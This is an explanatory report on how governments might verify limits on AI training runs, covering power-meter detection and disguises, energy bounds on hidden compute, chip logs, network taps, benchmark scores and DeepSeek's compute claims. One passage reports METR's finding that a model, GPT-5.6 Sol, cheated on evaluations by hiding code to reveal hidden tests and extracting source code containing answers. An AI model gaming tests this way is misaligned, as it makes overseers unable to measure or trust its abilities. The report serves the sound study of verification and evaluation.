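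A real training run doesn't repeat its steps at a perfectly steady rate, since it slows down when a chip overheats or a network link becomes congested. To allow for this, their detector cuts five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces, measures the strength of each frequency in each piece, and looks for a strong frequency that changes only gradually from one piece to the next. The method comes from sonar and the search for gravitational waves.

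When the operator did not try to hide the training, the detector found at least 96% of training runs at a 1% false-alarm rate. A simpler test that looked for a fixed frequency found 98% of runs with a perfectly steady rhythm but only 23% when the rhythm varied moderately. The meter had to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Ordinary electricity records may help to find an unknown site, but they are therefore far too coarse for recognising training inside a known one.

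The researchers next let the simulated operator disguise the training in eight ways. In 43 of the 46 versions they tried, the detector still caught at least 95% of the runs. The most effective disguise hid training in 73% of the five-minute windows. A run lasts much longer than that, however, so they combined the evidence from a whole day:

| Time observed | Share of best-disguised runs caught |
|---|---|
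| 1 hour | 44% |
| 6 hours | 75% |
| 24 hours | 87% |

Watching for longer would hardly help, because 25 of the 26 undetected runs produced so little evidence that this test would probably never detect them.

A small model trained with this disguise also needed 93% more computing to reach the same quality. Another disguise needed 267% more, and the detector caught every run that used it within six hours. With 93% more computing, a run that would normally take 10,000 H100s 29 days would take 56. That gives monitors more time to detect it, but a government determined to build the model might accept the delay. The extra computing needed for large runs is uncertain, because the test model had only 30 million parameters. Better tuning reduced the increase from 93% to 81%.

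In most of the simulation's tests, the main training run took up 90% of the power used for AI, and it never took up less than 20%, so the results do not cover a run that uses 1% of a very large site. The detector looks for cycles lasting between about 0.6 and 3.3 seconds, so it would miss the main rhythm of the 100-billion-parameter example from the first section, which would take about 7.5 seconds per step on 10,000 H100s. Monitors could search for slower cycles, but they would have to analyse longer pieces of the recording.

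Perhaps the biggest practical difficulty is that other work can have a similar rhythm to training. The researchers simulated five loads that were not ordinary training, including inference requests arriving in regular waves and a fault-free power controller that switched up and down. Their classifiers labelled each one as training at least 97% of the time. An operator running large batches of inference overnight might therefore trigger a false alarm.

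### How often an alarm would be right

Even if a detector makes few mistakes, most of its alarms can be false, because days without hidden training vastly outnumber days with it. The share of alarms that are correct depends on how often hidden training happens, how often the detector catches it, and how often it flags a site where there is none.

Suppose the detector catches 87% of hidden runs and falsely flags 0.1% of site-days without one, where a site-day is one site watched for one day. If one site-day in 1,000 contains a hidden run, then 1,000 site-days produce on average 0.87 correct alarms and about one false alarm, so about 47% of alarms are correct. If hidden runs are ten times rarer, only about 8% of alarms are correct.

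Kimpson and colleagues aimed for the 0.1% rate in their simulation but counted three false alarms in 2,000 innocent days, or 0.15%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.05% to 0.44%. The table shows the chance that an alarm is correct across that range.

| False alarms per innocent site-day | One hidden run per 100 site-days | One per 1,000 | One per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
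| 0.05% | 95% | 64% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 47% | 8% |
| 0.15% | 85% | 37% | 5% |
| 0.44% | 67% | 17% | 2% |

Nobody knows how often a government would cheat, so the choice of column is a matter of judgement. A government that deeply distrusts its rival might assume one hidden run per 100 site-days and conclude that an alarm is 90% likely to be right. The accused government, or a neutral one, might assume one per 10,000 site-days and put the chance at 8%. Governments could therefore disagree about whether an alarm showed a violation even if they all accepted the meter's readings.

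The calculation is for a test that restarts each day. The same test can run continuously and keep its total chance of a false alarm at 0.1%, if the site behaves like the simulation. But readings from ordinary work lower its running score, so it would take longer to detect a training run that began after weeks of such work.

A second check can make an alarm much more convincing. As an invented example, inspectors might visit after every alarm, recognise 90% of the hidden runs and wrongly suspect 5% of the innocent sites. With one hidden run per 10,000 site-days, an alarm they confirmed would have a 61% chance of being a real violation, up from 8% for the alarm alone. But the second check must be able to make different mistakes from the first. If a batch of inference jobs looks like training in a power meter's readings, it will probably look like training there again the next day, and it may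 also look like training in a current probe's readings.

The problem is worse for methods that watch individual chips. If one recording in 1,000 contained training, only about 3% of alarms would be correct at Rahman and Tajdari's false-alarm rate of 3.06%. Kimpson's rate of one alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would produce more than 11,000 alarms an hour across 100,000 chips. Monitors would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for alarms on thousands of chips at once. This would work for a large training run, but an operator that switched its servers to a new model without updating the declaration could produce the same pattern.

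### How much hidden computing the energy total allows

Recognising training is not enough if the agreement permits small training runs, as the MIRI draft does. Monitors would also have to know how much computing had taken place. Every operation uses energy, so an energy meter might provide a limit. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how tight that limit would be if the operator was trying to mislead the meter. They split the energy into three parts:

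total energy = declared operations × energy per declared operation + hidden operations × energy per hidden operation + overhead

Monitors see only the total energy use. The energy per operation varies widely, mainly with the number format but also with the numbers being multiplied. On an Nvidia A100 it ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules for 16-bit numbers alone. Monitors have to allow for an honest operator whose work uses a lot of energy per operation, so an operator whose declared work uses less could spend the difference on undeclared work.

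In the worst case, the declared work uses 42% of the chip's capacity. Uncertainty about how much energy that work uses could then hide undeclared operations equal to about 0.90 of capacity, and uncertainty about overhead could hide another 0.26, for a total of 1.16. The total can exceed one because an A100 can do twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones, and the researchers measure capacity in the declared 16-bit format.

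This upper limit is cautious, because a real schedule may not be able to combine all these advantages. In an experiment comparing honest and cheating runs that used the same total energy, the researchers hid up to 0.41 of the chip's capacity. The true maximum for this chip is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16, so a power meter alone is a very weak check on the amount of computing.

More information would tighten the limit. Each row of the table assumes that the conditions above it also hold.

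| What the monitors know or assume | Upper limit on hidden computing, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| The declared work used the declared number format | 1.16 |
| They can re-run the declared work and know the chip's clock speed | 0.34 |
| The hidden work uses as much energy per operation as two language-model tests did | 0.071 |
| The chip was already warm and loaded with data | 0.059 |

The result in the second row is hard to achieve because Kimpson and colleagues know of no method ready for use that would let monitors observe the clock speed of an untrusted chip. Without such a method, re-running the work leaves the limit at about one. They also assumed a small difference between the monitors' hardware and the operator's, after comparing only four A100s of the same model.

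Even 0.059 would be too loose for some agreements. If it also held for a site with 100,000 H100s, which nobody has tested, hidden computing could pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about two days and reach 10^25 FLOP in about 20 days.

### Chip logs and repeated calculations

The idea of re-running an operator's work predates these power experiments. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a complete system based on it in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, named after a language model. Each chip would occasionally save a hash of the model's parameters, a short code that changes if the parameters change. The developer would keep a record of the training, including the data, the settings and intermediate copies of the model. Inspectors would pick some chips at random, read their logs and ask the developer to show which run had produced each hash. They could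 then re-run short parts of the recorded training to check that the training led from one saved copy to the next.

Sampling makes these checks practical. If 1% of the chips at a site took part in an undeclared run, a random sample of about 300 chips would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, however large the site was. Re-running 1% of a training run of 10^25 FLOP would take 1,000 H100s about three days. Inspectors also have to allow for harmless differences between the original and re-run results, because chips round decimal numbers and may add them in a different order the second time.

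Shavit's system would provide much stronger evidence than a power trace. A developer that could not produce a training record for a logged model would come under suspicion, and a matching record would give inspectors the total number of operations. But the system depends on chips that keep accurate logs even when their owner wants to alter them. Kimpson and colleagues note that the protected monitoring software this would require does not exist yet.

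Mathematical proofs might one day replace some of the re-running. A zero-knowledge proof lets an operator show that it has done a calculation without revealing the data. But existing versions have weaknesses. One study that Kimpson and colleagues cite found that a "hollow" model could pass a proof of inference with little computation. Proofs of declared work also cannot show that the chips did nothing else.

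### Watching the network

Monitors who do not trust the chips could record the data travelling between them. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes fitting existing data centres with network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a fibre-optic cable. Customers' questions and a company's model parameters would pass through these cables, so the operator would keep the data and the monitors would receive only signed hashes.

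The monitors would later choose some of the recorded work at random. The operator would take the matching data to a secure room whose computers have no outside connection. These computers would check the data against the hashes, repeat the calculation, and release only the answer to a question agreed in advance, such as whether the work was permitted inference. Several computers from different suppliers would repeat the check so that neither government had to trust the other's chips. Guards and cameras would prevent people from moving cables or replacing equipment.

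Cankaya wants a system that can identify every pass through a model, because totals such as the FLOP in a run or the fraction of time spent training would leave too much room for cheating. The system exists only as a working draft, but the goal is for it to cost less than a tenth as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than a hundredth, and to take weeks or months to install. Cankaya asks outside experts to find mistakes in the draft before anyone attacks a working version in a laboratory. The draft links to the website of the engineering company Amodo Design for a first test of just one supporting measure, wiping the chips' memory.

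The taps would be useless if large amounts of data could bypass them, for instance by radio or through the power cables. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) argues that monitors can tolerate some hidden signals if they limit them to a few thousand bits a second. At 5,000 bits a second, copying a model with 70 billion parameters at one byte each would take more than three years. Copying the 100-billion-parameter example, at two bytes each, would take about ten. Even training methods that let distant sites exchange their results only once every 500 steps would be far too slow to be practical at that rate.

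The reasoning rests on a basic law of communication, the Shannon–Hartley theorem:

maximum bits per second = bandwidth × log₂(1 + signal strength ÷ noise strength)

With a bandwidth (the range of frequencies available) of one billion hertz, keeping a hidden signal below 1,000 bits a second requires noise about 1.4 million times stronger than the signal. MIRI proposes metal enclosures around groups of servers to weaken signals, transmitters that add unpredictable noise, and sensors that listen for anything unexpected. Some commercial enclosures already weaken radio signals by a factor of more than 1.4 million at many frequencies. Inspectors would also open some servers, and might destroy a few, to search for hidden parts.

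MIRI estimates that the parts would cost less than 1% as much as the monitored cluster, but that figure comes from three weeks of reading, and nobody has built the combined system. In MIRI's example, each enclosed group has eight racks of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which at 72 chips a rack would hold more than 1,000 H100-equivalents. A group that large could pass 10^24 FLOP within a month without sending parameter updates across the boundary, so monitors would have to account for the chips' time in some other way.

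Cankaya points out that a hash in the records may fail to match because the operator cheated, a stray particle changed a bit in memory, or the checking software made a mistake. If monitors routinely accept technical excuses, a cheater has less to fear, but if they treat every error as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse. Cankaya wants the two governments to measure the rate of innocent errors before the system goes into use, and to agree on a series of increasingly detailed investigations that must end by attributing each mismatch to error or malice. Nobody has yet designed that procedure, and Cankaya lists it among the questions for outside experts.

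## What a model's test scores say about how it was trained

A government that cannot put instruments inside a rival's data centres can still test the models that the rival releases. If a state bound by a training limit releases a model that does far better on standard tests than anyone expected, other governments may suspect a forbidden run. To make a case, they would have to show that the scores reflect real ability and that nobody could have reached this ability with the permitted computing. Results from 2026 suggest that both would be hard to show.

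### How a score can overstate ability

AI developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, usually marked automatically. One well-known benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 programming problems from the public records of real software projects. The model reads a description of a fault and writes a repair, which must pass tests that the model cannot see.

Because the projects are public, the original repairs can end up in a model's training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a check for this, in which GPT-5 questioned three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description. In one case, Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced the repair, including the line numbers, from the problem's identification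 number alone.

Many of the problems were also faulty. OpenAI picked 138 that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious defects in 59.4%. Some of the hidden tests require a detail missing from the description, such as the name of a new function, so they reject repairs that work. These faults lower most models' scores, but a model that has seen the original repair can still pass and will look stronger than the others. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning referred to the version of the software that had introduced the missing detail.

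Those 31 problems make up 6.2% of the benchmark. If an agreement banned models that scored above 75%, a model that solved all 31 and scored 78% would be banned, but if it had failed them, it would have scored about 72% and been legal. The defective problems from the audit make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every sound problem and no defective ones would score about 84%. A score well above that would suggest that the model had seen some of the answers, whatever the size of its training run.

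OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro. Frontier models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI has since examined that test as well. An outsider who saw only the rise might have suspected very large training runs. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points out that contaminated tests can make rivals' models look better, especially open-source ones, which gives a company a possible motive for discrediting the tests.

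Scores also depend on the harness, the software that supplies a model with tools, memory and instructions during a test. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the model has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores for OpenAI's Astra model with two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. A threshold of 80% would therefore permit or ban the same model depending on the harness. The test that produced the higher score also cost less, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

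ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare developers fairly, and the other harness to see how well a model performs with features its developer designed for it. An agreement about what a model could do when its owner uses it would probably need the higher score. But the extra 37 points are not evidence of secret training, because no training was needed to get them.

Confusing the two harnesses can make progress look faster than it was. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW had made the same mistake itself. With the Standard harness for both, Astra scored eight times as high as Sol instead of thirteen. That is still a remarkable jump, which ARC Prize considers a step change, so a score can still be surprising after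 correcting for the harness.

Cheating can distort a result even more. METR, an American non-profit organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, meaning the length of task that the model can complete half the time. It measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person. In its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. On another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR scored such attempts:

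| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

With a threshold of 24 hours, the model would be legal under METR's usual rule and illegal under the other two. Even the result under the usual rule could be disputed, because its confidence interval extends to 40 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below its Claude Mythos. METR's original chart showed time horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that pace, going from 11.3 to 270 hours would take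 about a year and a half.

METR does not regard any of the three figures as robust. It relied instead on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. From these it judged that the model was not far beyond the state of the art and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's voluntary safety rules. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated the model "High" for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risks, but below "High" for self-improvement. METR's judgement may well be right, but a hostile government would have little reason to accept it, because it rests partly on the developer's own figures.

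### How a score can understate ability

A poor test set-up can make a capable model look weak. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that the company was puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low results and changed the harness to retain the model's reasoning and condense long conversations. Sol then completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. A monitor using the original settings might have cleared a model that was over the threshold. A developer could also make a model perform below its real ability, and testers might not notice.

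The choice of test matters too, because models are better at some kinds of work than others. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. The update added longer and more open-ended tasks. One task was to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff did not consider any of the models' designs useful, Newsroom America reported. A model could therefore exceed a threshold based on programming while falling well short of one based on research judgement.

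Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what models can do in practice. In data from inside OpenAI and Google, models complete much shorter tasks than extrapolations from METR's chart predict. If Naam is right, a threshold based on benchmarks would ban some models that are not yet as useful as their scores imply.

Changing the tests can also widen or narrow the measured gap between countries, even if no one trains a new model. Artificial Analysis, a company that combines many benchmarks into one index, recently changed its method, and Chinese models fell slightly further behind on the added tests, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The best Chinese model scored 47 in late November, against 65 for the best American one. Some of that gap reflects newly released American models.

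### From ability back to computing

Even if everyone agreed on how capable a model was, they would still have to work out how much computing went into it. That is difficult because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less. If the amount needed falls by a constant factor each year, the calculation is:

estimated training compute = compute of the earlier model ÷ (yearly factor)^(years since then)

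Suppose a new model matches the test scores of one that took 10^26 FLOP to train two years earlier. The table shows how much compute the new model would have needed at four published rates of progress.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Estimated training compute | Time on 10,000 H100s | Above the MIRI draft's 10^24 limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1×10^25 FLOP | 32 days | yes |
| 6-fold | 3×10^24 FLOP | 8 days | yes |
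| 16-fold | 4×10^23 FLOP | 27 hours | no |
| 60-fold | 3×10^22 FLOP | 2 hours | no |

The same ability could come from a training run that used ten times the limit or one that used 3% of it. If the limit were 10^25 FLOP, only the slowest rate would suggest a violation, by a run barely over the limit.

The 3-fold rate comes from research by Anson Ho and others (2024). The 6-fold rate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025). The two highest rates come from Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), and they differ because they result from averaging the same data in different ways.

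These rates are all imprecise. Ho and colleagues estimate 6-fold, with a range from 1-fold to 50-fold. In the example, that range puts the compute needed for the new model anywhere from 10^26 down to 4×10^22 FLOP. Scher's overall estimate is about 20-fold, with an 80% confidence interval from 2 to 200. At 200-fold, the new model would have needed only 2.5×10^21 FLOP, too little to require even a report under the MIRI draft.

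The inference is stronger when less time has passed since the earlier model was trained. If that model were only six months old, the four rates would give estimates between 1.3×10^25 and 5.8×10^25 FLOP, all above a limit of 10^25. But a working agreement would gradually weaken the inference, because the newest legal 10^26 FLOP run would date from before the agreement and get older every year. On the other hand, an agreement that also restricted research might slow the improvement in methods, and rates measured in today's open competition would then underestimate the compute a violator had used.

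Even models released at almost the same time with similar performance can differ a lot in training compute. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly, but took about a fifth of the computing to train, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. An investigator who estimated GPT-5's training compute from Grok 4's would have overestimated it about fivefold before making any allowance for progress.

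### Why the estimates of progress differ

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The 3-fold estimate covers only pre-training, using models from 2012 to 2023, so it excludes improvements in post-training. Those improvements include the reinforcement learning that produced today's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The newer estimates include some of those gains, though developers publish little about how much computing they use for post-training.

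Scher also studies how quickly others can catch up with an ability that somebody has already reached, whereas much of the earlier research is about how quickly better methods improve the best models. Catching up can be faster because the followers know that the goal is possible, can copy published methods, and can train on the leading model's outputs. The catch-up rate is therefore more relevant to a government investigating a model that matches an old one. Using that rate favours the accused, because the catch-up estimates are higher.

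The methods differ as well. Ho and colleagues first combined 1,324 results from 38 benchmarks to give each of 179 models a single capability score. They then assumed this relationship:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here ln is the natural logarithm, k measures how much additional compute raises ability, and b represents the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes that Meta trained with the same recipe, and the growth rate of b comes from the leading models. With k at 0.168 and b rising by 0.297 a year, the compute needed to reach a given ability falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

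The weakest part is k, because it rests on only 12 models from three generations of Meta's Llama. Using each generation separately gives yearly factors of 5, 4 and 20. The researchers don't know why the newest generation gives such a different result.

Scher's method is simpler. For each of several capability levels, he found the models that had set a new low for the computing used to reach that level, and fitted a line through them to see how fast the minimum fell. The median across levels was a 16-fold fall per year, and an average weighted toward levels with better data was about 60-fold. But some lines are fitted to two or three models, and the results for individual levels range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. A commenter thought this suggested the method was unreliable. When Scher left out two models that the commenter considered unusually inefficient, the weighted average fell to 44-fold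 and the median stayed at 16-fold.

One comparison gives some support to the faster rates. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months after the company's Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute, which is close to what the 60-fold rate predicts. One pair of models cannot establish a general rate, but it shows that a developer can match its own earlier model with a much smaller training run.

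The rate may also differ with the size of the training run. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that some innovations save a larger share of the computing in larger runs. In one experiment, which Epoch AI describes, replacing an older design with a modern one cut the computing needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and 26 at 3×10^16 FLOP. These experiments were tiny by current standards, so nobody knows how well the pattern holds at 10^24 FLOP or above. If it holds, a rate based on very large runs could be wrong for the smaller ones that an agreement would allow.

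The Epoch AI article gives its writer's best guess as 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three other estimates, all between about 3-fold and 4-fold. An accuser could therefore cite respectable research for a low rate, and the accused could do the same for a high one.

Errors in the test scores become larger errors in the estimate of training compute. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-5 is only 0.14 points above OpenAI's earlier o3, but with k at 0.168 that corresponds to 2.3 times as much compute. The dispute over GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating would matter far more. By Ho and colleagues' formula for converting capability scores into time horizons, the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours corresponds to 0.86 points, or about 170 times as much compute. They fitted their formulas to earlier models with much shorter time horizons, so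 this number is only an illustration. Still, a decision about how to mark cheating could change the estimated size of a run by more than any plausible disagreement over one year's progress.

### Distillation and heavy inference

A developer can also get a strong model from a modest training run by distillation, which means training a "student" model on answers, code or worked solutions produced by a stronger "teacher" model. The student acquires some of the skills that the teacher needed much more computing power to learn by trial and error.

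Training a model on a stronger model's outputs can raise its test scores substantially. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Assuming 5,000 tokens per example, training even a 100-billion-parameter model on them would take only 2.4×10^21 FLOP, which a thousand H100s could do in under two hours. Epoch AI gives an older example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and took about 3% as much computing to train.

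Distillation appears to save more computing than it does because the usual accounting leaves out the computing used to train the teacher model, which may have been trained in another country or before the agreement. Whether the student model's developer has broken a limit then depends on whether the agreement counts the teacher's training compute, as Aguirre's rule would. Ho and colleagues excluded models they knew were distilled, but developers often do not disclose distillation. Scher included distilled models because a developer trying to catch up would normally use whatever models were available.

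Distillation's limits could help an investigator. It cannot reproduce all the abilities of a leading model or remove the need for advanced computing, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which carried a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents. It also requires an existing model to learn from, so distillation alone would be a poor explanation if a state's new model were clearly better than every model its developers could have used. If the new model were only as good as a foreign one, investigators could look for similarities between the two. Hindustan Times reports that Chinese models resemble American ones in measurable ways and sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. Such similarities may have other causes, since text produced by those chatbots is widespread on the web.

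Distillation probably explains part of why China's models are as good as they are. They perform about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, although the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, a think tank in Washington, estimates that without distillation the gap between the two countries' models could almost double. Anyone who judged a country's stock of chips by its models' ability alone might therefore conclude that China was hiding a large number of chips.

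Heavy use of inference can also raise a score without more training. With the Standard harness, the same trained model, Astra, scored from 17.5% on ARC-AGI-3 at the "low" reasoning setting to 62.7% at the maximum. With reasoning switched off, it scored 35.2%, higher than at the "low" setting. With the Provider Adapter, it scored above 96% at every setting.

This extra thinking takes little compute compared with training. A 100-billion-parameter model needs about 2×10^17 FLOP to produce a million tokens. Doing that for each of 500 test questions would take 10^20 FLOP, or one ten-thousandth of the MIRI draft's training limit. Scher's comparison of the two Qwen models involved such a trade, since the newer one produced many more tokens per answer and cost more to run. A monitor could reduce the problem by giving every model the same inference budget, but anyone setting a threshold to prevent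 dangerous uses would have to consider what the model could do with a larger budget.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

All of this assumes that the suspect model is available for testing. A secretly trained military model probably would not be, and even commercial developers withhold some models. OpenAI abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

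In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes a case in which public models alone did not clearly show how fast AI capabilities were advancing. METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025 (confidence interval 1.3 to 3 times). Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at released models could reasonably have believed that, apart from one jump, the pace had not changed. The acceleration became clear only after the company's internal models were included. METR could see this because Anthropic gave it unusually deep access, and Anthropic still removed some of the findings from the public version.

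Outside testers normally depend on the developer's cooperation. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR access to a version without the usual safeguards and to the model's raw reasoning. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI reviewed its report before publication. METR says its conclusions did not change, but it warns against treating the arrangement as robust formal oversight. A state hiding a violation would be unlikely to offer even this much access.

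Low scores on public models provide little reassurance. Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Chinese models have consistently trailed American ones over the past year, but that many people in Washington still fear a secret advantage the benchmarks do not capture. Qian considers many of these fears poorly founded, but tests of released models cannot refute them.

### Following up a surprising result

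A government can still use a surprising score to decide where to look. Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test a method for detecting sudden changes in the pace of progress. When the pace doubled, the method usually detected it within two or three months, but it also raised an alarm in 38% of simulations where nothing had changed. If a government initially thought there was a 10% chance of a change, an alarm would raise that to only about 23%, even if the method caught every real change. A real change also need not involve a violation. In the historical data, the method found that the pace had almost doubled from April 2024, when there was no limit to violate.

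Better testing could rule out some innocent explanations. Testers could write new questions in private, so that no model could have seen the answers, and run each model with several harnesses. They could also check the records of each attempt for cheating. If the model still scored far above any model its developers could have made by distillation, the main remaining explanations would be a large training run or a much better method.

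More benchmarks could not show which of those it was. The developer could show it by giving inspectors a training record to re-run in part, as Shavit proposed, provided the inspectors could also confirm that the record was complete. But if the developer had found a much better method, the record would reveal it to foreign competitors. The method might also count as restricted research under the MIRI draft. A developer that had stayed within the compute limit could therefore have good reasons to withhold the record.

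## Accusations and denials over AI training so far

There has been no international limit on AI training, so no government has accused another of breaking one. The closest disputes concern American export controls and companies' claims about their own models. They pose a similar problem because one side makes a claim about a training run that the other side cannot inspect. Most centre on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer.

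### The $5.6 million run

In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a model that performed about as well as leading American ones. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts its full training at 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s. Nvidia could sell the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, to China until the United States banned such sales in October 2023. Pre-training took about 2.66 million of the chip-hours, extending the length of text the model could handle took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the total comes to $5.576 million.

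DeepSeek stated in its report that this figure excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data. Many commentators still took it as the cost of developing the model, and critics objected that it left out most of the expense. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek's servers alone had cost about $1.6 billion. DeepSeek's figure is also based on the price of renting the 2,048 chips used in the run, which would have cost about $60 million to buy at $30,000 each.

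*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) mentions that some critics also doubted the chip-hours. It compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1, a model of similar or lower ability that took 30.84 million hours, 11 times as many, on faster H100s.

### Checking the numbers

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. This design is called a mixture of experts, because the model sends each token to a few specialised parts of itself. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual approximation gives:

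6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3×10^24 FLOP

The pre-training hours add up to 9.6 billion chip-seconds. Each chip therefore had to average about 3.4×10^14 FLOP a second, or 35% of its peak speed for 16-bit numbers. That is an ordinary rate, so the reported hours were enough for the reported run.

A later paper from the company, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), allows a second check. It reports that 2,048 chips processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that speed, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days and 2.67 million chip-hours, almost exactly the reported number. An outside estimate in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) is 2.9×10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours. These checks show that DeepSeek's figures are consistent, but all of them rely on the company's description of the run.

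According to Zhao and colleagues, training V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for the largest Llama 3.1 model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Meta trained on a similar amount of text, so this tenfold difference accounts for most of the gap between V3 and Llama 3.1.

An investigator who used DeepSeek-V3's total parameters in the formula would get 6×10^25 FLOP, 18 times the correct figure. The reported chips could not have performed that many operations in the reported time, so the investigator might wrongly conclude that DeepSeek had hidden most of its computing.

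Outsiders can count the parameters in V3's published weights, but not the tokens used to train it. If DeepSeek had secretly used twice as many tokens as it reported, the chips would have had to run at about 70% of their 16-bit peak to finish in the reported hours. That would be exceptionally fast, so a much larger run would probably also have taken more hours than reported.

The arithmetic supports DeepSeek's account of the final run but gives little information about the earlier work. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, think a final run may account for a fifth or less of a development programme's computing. If that holds for V3, the whole programme took at least 14 million H800-hours, enough to occupy 2,048 chips for more than nine months. DeepSeek also trained V3 on outputs from one of its R1 reasoning models, and the total excludes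 the cost of training that model.

Under a limit of 10^25 FLOP, the final run would have been legal, but the programme would have used at least 1.6×10^25 FLOP. The dispute over what DeepSeek left out would then be about whether the agreement counted experiments.

### How many chips DeepSeek had

Estimates of DeepSeek's total stock were much larger than 2,048 chips. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 H100s. SemiAnalysis also estimated about 50,000 chips of that generation, but made up of 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s and 30,000 of the slower H20s. At the conversion rate ChinaTalk uses for the H20, that mix is equivalent to about 24,500 H100s.

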